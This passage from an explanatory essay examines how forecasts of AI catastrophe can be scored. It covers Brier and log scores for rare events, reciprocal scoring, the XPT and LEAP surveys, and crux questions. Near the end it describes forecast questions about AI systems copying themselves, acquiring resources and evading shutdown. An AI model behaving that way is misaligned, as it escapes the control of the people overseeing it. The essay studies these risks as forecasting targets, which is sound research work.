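The last two rows are rough because only four or five of the events below 1% would happen, and the normal approximation is poor for such small numbers. Still, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough, or around a thousand if the organiser asked only about events below 1%.

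Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and that outcome is about twenty times more likely if the true probability is one in a million than if it is 1%. So it is not true in general that scoring can't detect overestimates of tail risks.

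### Why AI catastrophe supplies no such test

A thousand questions about rare events is a large but not unreasonable number. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated and resolved 1,499 questions automatically. If the true probabilities were spread evenly, only about 15 of those would fall below 1%, but organisers could deliberately ask about rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in seismology, where forecasters also deal with low probabilities. Seismologists can ask whether a large earthquake will strike each of many regions in each of many weeks, so results accumulate.

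AI catastrophe is a single event, and splitting it into more questions adds little. Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are not independent, since someone wrong about whether advanced AI would resist human control is likely to be wrong about all three. A forecaster could instead build a track record on a thousand rare events of other kinds, such as earthquakes, bank failures and deaths from lightning. A good record would show that she handles small probabilities well, but not that she understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about AI therefore holds, but mainly because of the missing reference class rather than the hundred million questions.

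Time is the other obstacle. A review published by Open Philanthropy points out that a proper experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce each result. Some existing forecasts are already old enough to score. *Long range subjective probability* scores judgements that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about slow political changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Researchers who wait long enough can therefore score forecasts of some distant and fairly unusual events. But one rare event can undo decades of evidence about who forecasts best. When the researchers recalculated the results for alternative histories, they found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon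 before 2022, and that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it.

### What it costs to be wrong about a small probability

A forecaster who is paid according to her score has little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Suppose the organisers pay $100 for each point of the Brier or log score. The table shows how much a forecaster would expect to lose if she believes one of the XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts) but reports the other. It also includes two other cases for comparison.

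| She believes | She reports | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | $0.07 | $1.87 |
| 3% | 0.38% | $0.07 | $3.61 |
| One in a million | 1% | $0.01 | $1.00 |
| 50% | 60% | $1.00 | $2.04 |

Under the Brier score, the disagreement between the two groups is worth 7 cents. Mistaking an even chance for 60% costs about fifteen times as much, although few governments would change a policy over that error. The log score penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily, but the disagreement is still worth only $1.87, and the forecaster would have to wait until 2100 to be paid. At 3% interest, that payment is worth about 21 cents in 2026.

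These sums also measure the reward for doing research. If a forecaster would say 3% without much thought but 0.38% after a month of reading, she can expect the month to earn her 7 cents under the Brier score. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) makes the general point that some proper scoring rules give a forecaster much more reason than others to improve her belief before she reports it. Organisers could pay far more than $100 a point, but they would then pay large sums for good forecasts on ordinary questions too, unless they used a rule designed for rare events. The choice of rule can also affect who wins. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared a wide range of proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that their conclusions varied greatly with the rule.

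### Does the log score reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes forecasts of AI risk upwards. Under the log score, the penalty is infinite for forecasting 0% if the event happens, but tiny for forecasting 1% if it doesn't. They reason that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should therefore report a figure near the top of her range.

The first two rows of the table show that the asymmetry is real, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability p could take several values, and let m be their average, weighted by how plausible she finds each one. The expected log score is linear in p, so averaging over her uncertainty replaces p with m, and her best report is m however widely the values are spread. The same is true of the Brier score.

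If a forecaster gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, her honest report is their mean, about 2.8%. She should use the same figure if someone offers her a bet. If she reports 10% to be safe, under a logarithmic scoring rule that pays $100 a point, she can expect to do $3.95 worse than if she had reported the mean.

In another footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the rule calls for the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". That is a fair point about how readers understand the number. The median in this example is 0.55%, a fifth of the mean, and a reader who hears "2.8%" would not guess that three of the forecaster's four estimates were 1% or less. This supports publishing the range along with the mean, but it doesn't give the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

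A better argument for upward shading depends on how people feel about money. The usual theory of proper scoring assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes work by Winkler and Murphy in 1970 on people who dislike risk, whose best report moves towards equal probabilities for all outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, this raises a small probability towards 50%. People who mind losses more than they enjoy gains also distort their reports, and *Lossed in translation* offers a version of the Brier score with adjusted payments that brought reports close to the true probabilities in an experiment. The lack of any penalty after extinction instead encourages lower estimates, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats a warning that this probably makes Metaculus forecasts too optimistic.

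### Asking for very small probabilities

How a question asks for a small probability may matter more than the scoring rule. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median probability for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning at about one in 300,000, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

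It is hard to say which answer is closer to what these people believed. Some of them chose the lowest probability among the examples. When the institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining one. They may have meant only that extinction from AI is very unlikely, without a particular number in mind. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the probability of doom at 15%.

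When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts and superforecasters to see whether they would be as easy to sway. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% would become about one in 260,000.

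Earlier research gives some reason to expect overestimates. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews several studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. Specialists can find rare events hard to picture even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical experts about cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. The experts found it very hard or impossible to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics. Asking them to choose between lotteries instead worked no better, because the lotteries described situations that were too rare or unethical.

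Researchers can at least test different methods on risks with known frequencies. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to one in 70,000 after he told her the figure for lightning. The correct answer is about one in 50,000. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a larger experiment of this kind. Among its first few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others. Karger was hopeful about this research, but he said of the existing estimates that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also thought it would be difficult to apply findings from risks with a known frequency to risks without one.

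### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that people have to make judgements about the future anyway, and that numbers make those judgements clearer. She worked at Metaculus when she wrote it and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use words like "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently. She also thinks a policymaker should care less about the exact probability of extinction than about what would raise or lower it. For example, one might ask how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the risk of nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons have rarely been used in war.

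Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus users gave it a probability of 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still reporting that it wouldn't happen. These forecasts were clearly more useful than the headlines. But the question resolved within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that track records are valuable for geopolitical questions like this one.

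Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. In a way the error supports Hickman, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". It also shows how easily someone who works with forecasts can make mistakes with very small numbers.

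Some evidence suggests that precise numbers are useful for rare events. A US Holocaust Memorial Museum article quotes Barbara Mellers, whose team found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when the researchers replaced exact probabilities with words or a few broad categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This counts against the idea that exact figures for unlikely events are always false precision, though again the evidence comes from events whose outcomes forecasters could check.

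The *Doom Debates* episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian thinking, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and so can apply to any event. The dispute is old, and *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They think the existing estimates of AI risk lack justification and that this could change, although they don't expect it to.

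Aryeh Englander's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes what may be the most awkward point for them. He accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they have no track record for it either. Englander agrees that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and adds that those policies should also work if the risk is high.

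Their essay gives a partial answer by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who finds even a 1% chance of extinction intolerable could reasonably place the burden on AI companies instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks instead how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster economic growth that advanced AI might bring. A government with such a limit would only need to know whether the risk was above or below it. But if the limit were 1%, the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median would still lead to opposite decisions.

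## The case for paying forecasters to predict one another

An organiser can't wait until 2100 to pay for a forecast about 2100, but she can pay now based on how it compares with other people's forecasts. Economists call this peer prediction. John Maynard Keynes described the main danger in 1936 with an imaginary newspaper contest, in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. A reader who wants the prize ignores her own taste, and the winning answer can end up far from anyone's honest opinion. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that a tournament can avoid this if the participants are good forecasters and know that the others are too.

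### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Members of each team research the question, share what they find with their teammates and submit individual forecasts. The organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If she says 5% and the other team's median is 3%, her penalty is 0.02² = 0.0004.

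Suppose a forecaster is paid to predict another team's median forecast and has no idea how that team's thinking might differ from her own. She expects its members to work hard and forecast well, so her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth. The organiser gets an honest forecast and can pay for it the same week.

This is an equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts in which no forecaster can win more by changing only her own. Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

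If all three answer 0, anyone who switches to a better answer breaks the agreement and loses the prize. The same is true if they all answer 100 million or all answer 500 million, so each of these is an equilibrium. The organiser can't just forbid the lazy answers, because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful one. To rule them out, Karger and colleagues assume that:

- at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the work;
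- Bob and Charlie know that someone like Anna is taking part, though they needn't know who;
- the prize is large enough to justify the effort;
- everyone believes that careful research will lead the others to the same answer.

Anna will then answer 500 million whatever happens, and Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the research and answering 500 million too.

The argument relies heavily on the all-or-nothing prize, which lets Anna alone spoil any lazy agreement. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend the payment based on the other team's median. If Anna's eleven teammates answer 0, the median is 0 however diligent she is, and the opposing team earns most by answering 0 as well. This payment rules out the lazy equilibrium only if forecasters expect most of the other team to do the work. That is a stronger assumption, although a reasonable one for people who have already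 excelled in forecasting tournaments.

### Ten questions about June 2021

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would be known within four weeks. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers.

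Everyone received $5. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy did not affect their pay. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions. The errors in the table are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

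| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The reciprocal group clearly beat the control group on both measures. On the middle estimates, it was almost level with the Brier group. On the full set of percentiles, the Brier group was somewhat better, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The standard errors are about 0.05 for each group, so the reciprocal group could still be worse than the Brier group on the middle estimates by roughly 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 that the Brier group gained over the control group.

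On two questions, people paid to match the superforecasters (the reciprocal group) gave nearly the same answers as people paid to match reality (the Brier group), and they weren't close to the superforecasters. The median forecast for earthquakes was 133 in the reciprocal group, 130 in the Brier group and 180 among the superforecasters. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the medians were about 122,000, 118,000 and 75,000. The theory predicts this result for forecasters who don't know how the panel's view differs from their own. The experiment is less informative about people who do know, and anyone who has followed the debate over AI risk knows roughly what superforecasters think.

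### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The second study dealt with questions that nobody can ever resolve, such as how many lives a proposed mask mandate would save. An organiser might ask for the expected number of deaths if there is a mandate and if there isn't, then subtract. But governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster could reasonably expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even if she is sure that masks work. Questions about whether new AI laws would reduce risk have the same problem, since a frightening incident could both prompt new laws and raise estimates of the danger.

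Karger and colleagues instead asked forecasters to imagine that the US government introduced a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Such a forecast can't be scored against an actual outcome, so the researchers used reciprocal scoring. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with no new policy, under each of eleven single policies, and under two combinations of policies. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then with their teammates for the rest of the two weeks.

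The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). The forecasters expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The median forecaster thought the bundle would save 48,000 lives in 2020 and the stay-at-home order alone would save 27,500. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives that year.

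Later research supports parts of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe that found restrictions on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) suggests that the scientists measured what such an order adds to existing restrictions, while the forecasters counted its total effect. The article also warns against making too much of agreement with the scientific literature, because a forecaster might just find the best paper and report its results. Two teams that rely on the same paper will agree with each other even if it is wrong.

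The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. For 2020 the median was about 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,000, and the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by 29 September. Forecasters paid by the Brier score might have done just as badly, and this was only one epidemic. But the error shows that people with excellent records can be wrong in the same direction, and reciprocal scoring rewards them when they are.

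### Daily scores from other forecasters

Peer prediction can also work alongside ordinary scoring, giving forecasters feedback while they wait for the outcome. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* with 891 workers from an online job site, who made forecasts about sport, politics, business and entertainment for a week in October 2018. The 18 questions included whether the price of Bitcoin would rise above $6,500 on the last day.

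The formula rewarded two workers for agreeing on the same question and deducted money if their answers to different questions also matched. Someone who says 90% to everything gains nothing, because she agrees with others just as often on unrelated questions as on the same one.

One group of workers received a Brier payment at the end of the week, and another received a peer payment every day. A third group received both, with each payment halved so that the expected total was the same. The last group received the Brier payment and a daily message with their quartile in the peer rankings.

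Daily payments made people more active. Both groups that received them revised their forecasts more and returned to the site more often than the group paid only by the Brier score. The group that received only a daily ranking returned less often. Mandal and colleagues then compared the 75 most active people in each group and found that, among them, the ranking was associated with more revisions. But they chose this comparison to explain a disappointing result, and very active people may respond to a ranking differently from everyone else.

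The extra activity didn't produce better forecasts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average final accuracy was 0.725 with the Brier payment alone, 0.720 with peer payments alone, 0.726 with the Brier payment and a ranking, and 0.717 with both payments. None of these averages differed significantly. On easy questions, some ways of combining the forecasts gave worse results for the groups with daily payments, perhaps because the payments encouraged people to change answers that were already good. Mandal and colleagues observed only seven days of forecasting, but they expect the combination of Brier payments and rankings to do best over longer periods.

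### When a forecaster thinks the others are wrong

An AI expert at the 75th percentile in the XPT put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. If an organiser pays this expert more the closer her forecast is to the superforecasters' median, and she knows roughly what they think, she earns the most by reporting about 0.4%.

Karger and colleagues' own model makes it possible to work out how far she would go. Let θ be the true answer, f her forecast and m the average forecast of the others. Apart from the cost of her effort, her satisfaction is

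−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²,

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

f = (α × her belief + π × her expectation of m) / (α + π).

(The paper leaves out the division, which makes no difference if α and π add up to 1.) In the model, every forecaster receives independent and unbiased evidence, so she expects the others to agree with her on average. Both parts of the formula are then equal, and she reports her belief. If she believes 12% but expects the others to say 0.4%, her report depends on the weights.

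| What she cares about | What she reports |
|---|---|
| Only the truth | 12% |
| The truth and the prize equally | 6.2% |
| The prize nine times as much as the truth | 1.6% |
| Only the prize | 0.4% |

The money at stake may be small. If the organiser deducts $100 times the squared distance, with probabilities written as decimals, the expert loses only $1.35 by reporting 12% instead of 0.4%, and many people would pay that to state their real view. A large prize for the few closest forecasters would be a stronger incentive. The small penalty also gives her little reason to research the question carefully, as with the Brier score for rare events.

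Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit forecasters with such good records that nobody would expect them to be biased. They note that superforecasters were well calibrated across a wide range of questions in tournaments funded by a US intelligence agency. This is persuasive for elections and oil prices, but the expert can accept that superforecasters are good at forecasting in general and still think that they underestimate AI. Their record can't settle that because it contains no comparable event.

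The assumption that careful research leads people to the same answer also looks doubtful here. In their 2025 paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that neither side moved the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite payments for persuasive arguments. The XPT seems to have produced at least two high-effort answers, whereas Anna, Bob and Charlie had only one to agree on.

In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at 15%. Four people thought the other team might be biased. A 15% adjustment would hardly matter, since it would turn a forecast of 12% into about 10%. But those teams had similar views, whereas the expert's estimate is thirty times the superforecasters'.

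Other forms of peer prediction are fairer to people with minority opinions. Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many people will choose each answer. Respondents earn a bonus if their answer is more common than people predicted. Because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, even a respondent in the minority can expect to earn the bonus by answering honestly. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people's answers to online surveys more honest.

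The XPT participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which fits the tendency that Prelec's method relies on. But the theory requires that people share assumptions before they look at their own evidence, and AI experts and superforecasters may not. The method also rewards honesty without testing accuracy, so people who sincerely believe something false can still earn the bonus.

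An organiser could also pay forecasters to predict each camp's answers separately. Karger and colleagues describe such a proposal for policy towards China, in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought will say. The expert with the 12% estimate could then earn money by understanding the sceptics without pretending to be one. The organiser would get a good account of both positions, but would still have to decide between them.

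### Private information and published medians

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore facts that the other team won't know. Suppose a forecaster reads an important article in a language that few people speak. It changes her own view, but it won't change the other team's median if nobody there has read it.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, the whole team would miss it about 60% of the time. An employee of an AI company who has seen an alarming internal test may be the only participant who knows about it, and her contract may forbid her to tell her teammates. Even if someone on the other team finds out, they have to convince enough people to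 move the median.

Published estimates cause the opposite problem, because everybody knows them and knows that the others know them too. Since 2023, anyone asked to predict what superforecasters think about extinction from AI has been able to look up the published estimate of 0.38%. Relying on that estimate can keep new evidence out of the forecasts even if everyone is trying hard.

Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate lies halfway between the published figure and the figure her own research suggests. She expects the other forecasters' research, on average, to point to her honest estimate. If they report honestly, she therefore expects their reports to average halfway between the published figure and her honest estimate. To match them, she should give her own research a weight of a quarter instead of a half. If everyone does the same, she should reduce the weight to an eighth, and so on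 until they all repeat the published figure.

Caring about the truth limits the damage. Let r be the share of her concern that goes to the truth, with the rest going to the prize, and let k be the weight that everyone gives to their own research. In equilibrium,

k = r/2 + (1 − r)k/2, so k = r/(1 + r).

Suppose the published figure is 0.38% and her research suggests 2%. If she cares only about the truth, k is a half, the honest weight, and she reports 1.19%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, k falls to a third and she reports 0.92%. If she cares only about the prize, k falls to zero and she reports 0.38%. Karger and colleagues' model doesn't produce this effect because its forecasters start with no information in common.

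In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 participants said they had done something a little like this, using their own team's median, which the website displayed, as a guide to the other team's median "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Karger and colleagues suggest several ways to discourage laziness, and these would also help with published figures. Organisers can require everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion, recruit people who care about their reputation among teammates, and have outside judges reward original and well-supported reasoning. These measures give forecasters a reason to do the research, though the reciprocal score would still encourage them to move their final number towards the published one.

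### What the XPT paid for

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, but they asked for each person's own probability separately from her predictions of other people's. An expert could honestly report 12% as her own view and predict 0.4% for the superforecasters without hurting her score, because only the prediction was scored. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 therefore come from the forecasters' own probabilities, which earned no reciprocal payment.

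This avoided pressure to conform, but nobody earned anything for thinking harder about their own long-run probability. Astral Codex Ten accepts this, arguing that at some point we have to trust reasonable people with good track records to say what they think.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed pairing questions in this way before the tournament, and called it shadowing. They expected some forecasters to complain that the two questions were almost the same, since accuracy about outcomes and accuracy about other people's forecasts are closely correlated, at least in the short run. They also valued the speed of the feedback, because a team could learn within days how well it had predicted another team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics. But a forecaster who learns that she overestimated the superforecasters' median has learned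 nothing about pandemics. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend caution with them unless they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that can be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk in the tournament.

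One interpretation is that these people are better forecasters, so their lower estimates deserve more weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) give this some support by including measures based on other people's forecasts among five kinds of evidence for identifying skilled forecasters before outcomes are known. Someone who predicts others well has probably listened to their arguments, which should help with her own forecasts too.

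But the pattern could also arise without any difference in skill. Suppose the group's median is 0.4%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between the real median and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0% guesses 0.2% and is wrong by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 12% guesses 6.2% and is wrong by 5.8 points, 29 times as much. The errors differ because a low estimate can't be far from a median that is close to zero. If the score measures distance in percentage points, people with high estimates will tend to look like poor judges of others whether or not they are right about the risk.

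The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This could reflect a shared view of how fragile civilisation is, or just a habit of using larger numbers for unlikely events.

A better test would check whether people who predicted others well were also more accurate on questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 such questions and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well, which gives no reason to prefer the group with the lower estimates. But good predictors of other people's views could belong to either group, so this comparison doesn't show whether they are more accurate.

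### LEAP's question about 2030

LEAP used a different version of the idea in its question about the speed of AI progress, where it asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would say at the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each of three scenarios as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

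In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of becoming president. The blogger titotal made the same criticism in more detail and discussed it with the institute. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

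Two experts can give the same answer to this question for different reasons. One might put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, and expect 85% of the panel to report it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't. The share she expects to report rapid progress is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to report it as rapid, so he would also answer 25%.

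The institute's original reading would be right in some cases. Bouchard gives the example of asking in advance what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thinks that a forecaster who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 100%. But if the organisers score answers by squared error, her best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probability, which is 51%. When the evidence will be so clear that everyone agrees, the expected share equals the probability of the event.

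Respondents would have to know this to answer correctly, and the question was easy to misread. A forecaster on the panel said in the discussion that he had taken it to mean the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. One of the LEAP report's co-authors, who wasn't speaking for the institute, defended the design as a way to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. He cited the 2021 work on reciprocal scoring as a precedent.

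LEAP's version has one clear advantage over predicting today's opinions, because the panelists who vote in 2030 will have seen five more years of AI progress. But they may still disagree about what they have seen. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while the co-author said some respondents believed it had already happened by 2025. If the panel is still as divided in 2030, the vote will partly depend on how each panelist interprets the scenario descriptions.

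## The case for judging forecasters on questions that resolve soon

An organiser who wants to score forecasters against events without waiting until 2100 can ask about the next few years. Paying people to predict one another also gives quick results, but it scores them against opinions. Supporters of short-run questions hope to learn from the outcomes whom to trust, since someone who understood AI well enough to predict 2025 may also have useful views about 2100. They also hope to learn which long-run beliefs should change. Two people who disagree about 2100 can write down what they expect to see by 2030, then compare their predictions with what happened.

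Both hopes depend on finding short-run questions that bear on the long run. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues called such proxies "elusive". The Forecasting Research Institute has since run two studies to look for them and has scored the XPT questions that have resolved.

### What the answer to a question is worth

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call a short-run question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's long-run forecast. In their example, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her long-run forecast to 28%.

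These three numbers determine a fourth. If U is the catastrophe and C is the short-run event, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Alice's forecast if the event doesn't happen must therefore be 15.7%.

| By 2030, AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | Alice's probability | Her forecast for 2100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | +8 points |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | −4.3 points |

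Alice expects the news to move her forecast by 5.6 points on average, but the upward and downward moves must cancel out, because if she expected the news to raise her forecast on balance, she should raise it today.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the value of a crux on a logarithmic scale, because they think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match the expected gain in log score. A forecaster who believes p and reports it expects a log penalty of

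H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Alice's expected penalty is 0.500 today. Once she knows the answer to the crux, it will be 0.593 or 0.435, depending on the answer, with a weighted average of 0.490. The crux is therefore worth 0.010. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so the crux is worth about 2% of an oracle. Its value is small even though it moves her forecast by several points, because both 28% and 15.7% leave her very unsure.

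The measure accounts for how likely an event is, so an event that would greatly alarm a forecaster is worth little as a crux if she is almost certain it won't happen. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% would also contradict herself if she expected more than a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%. So she isn't necessarily stubborn if no question seems likely to change her mind.

### Twenty points apart

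Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety and generalist researchers who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant worked 31.

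Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned. After eight weeks of written debate and moderated video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of the policy response to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

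Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics said that killing everyone is hard and would require many things to go wrong. The concerned group said that nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, and that companies have reasons to hurry.

Participants and moderators proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face doesn't settle this,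 because the question requires an evaluator's verdict on all three abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
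| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

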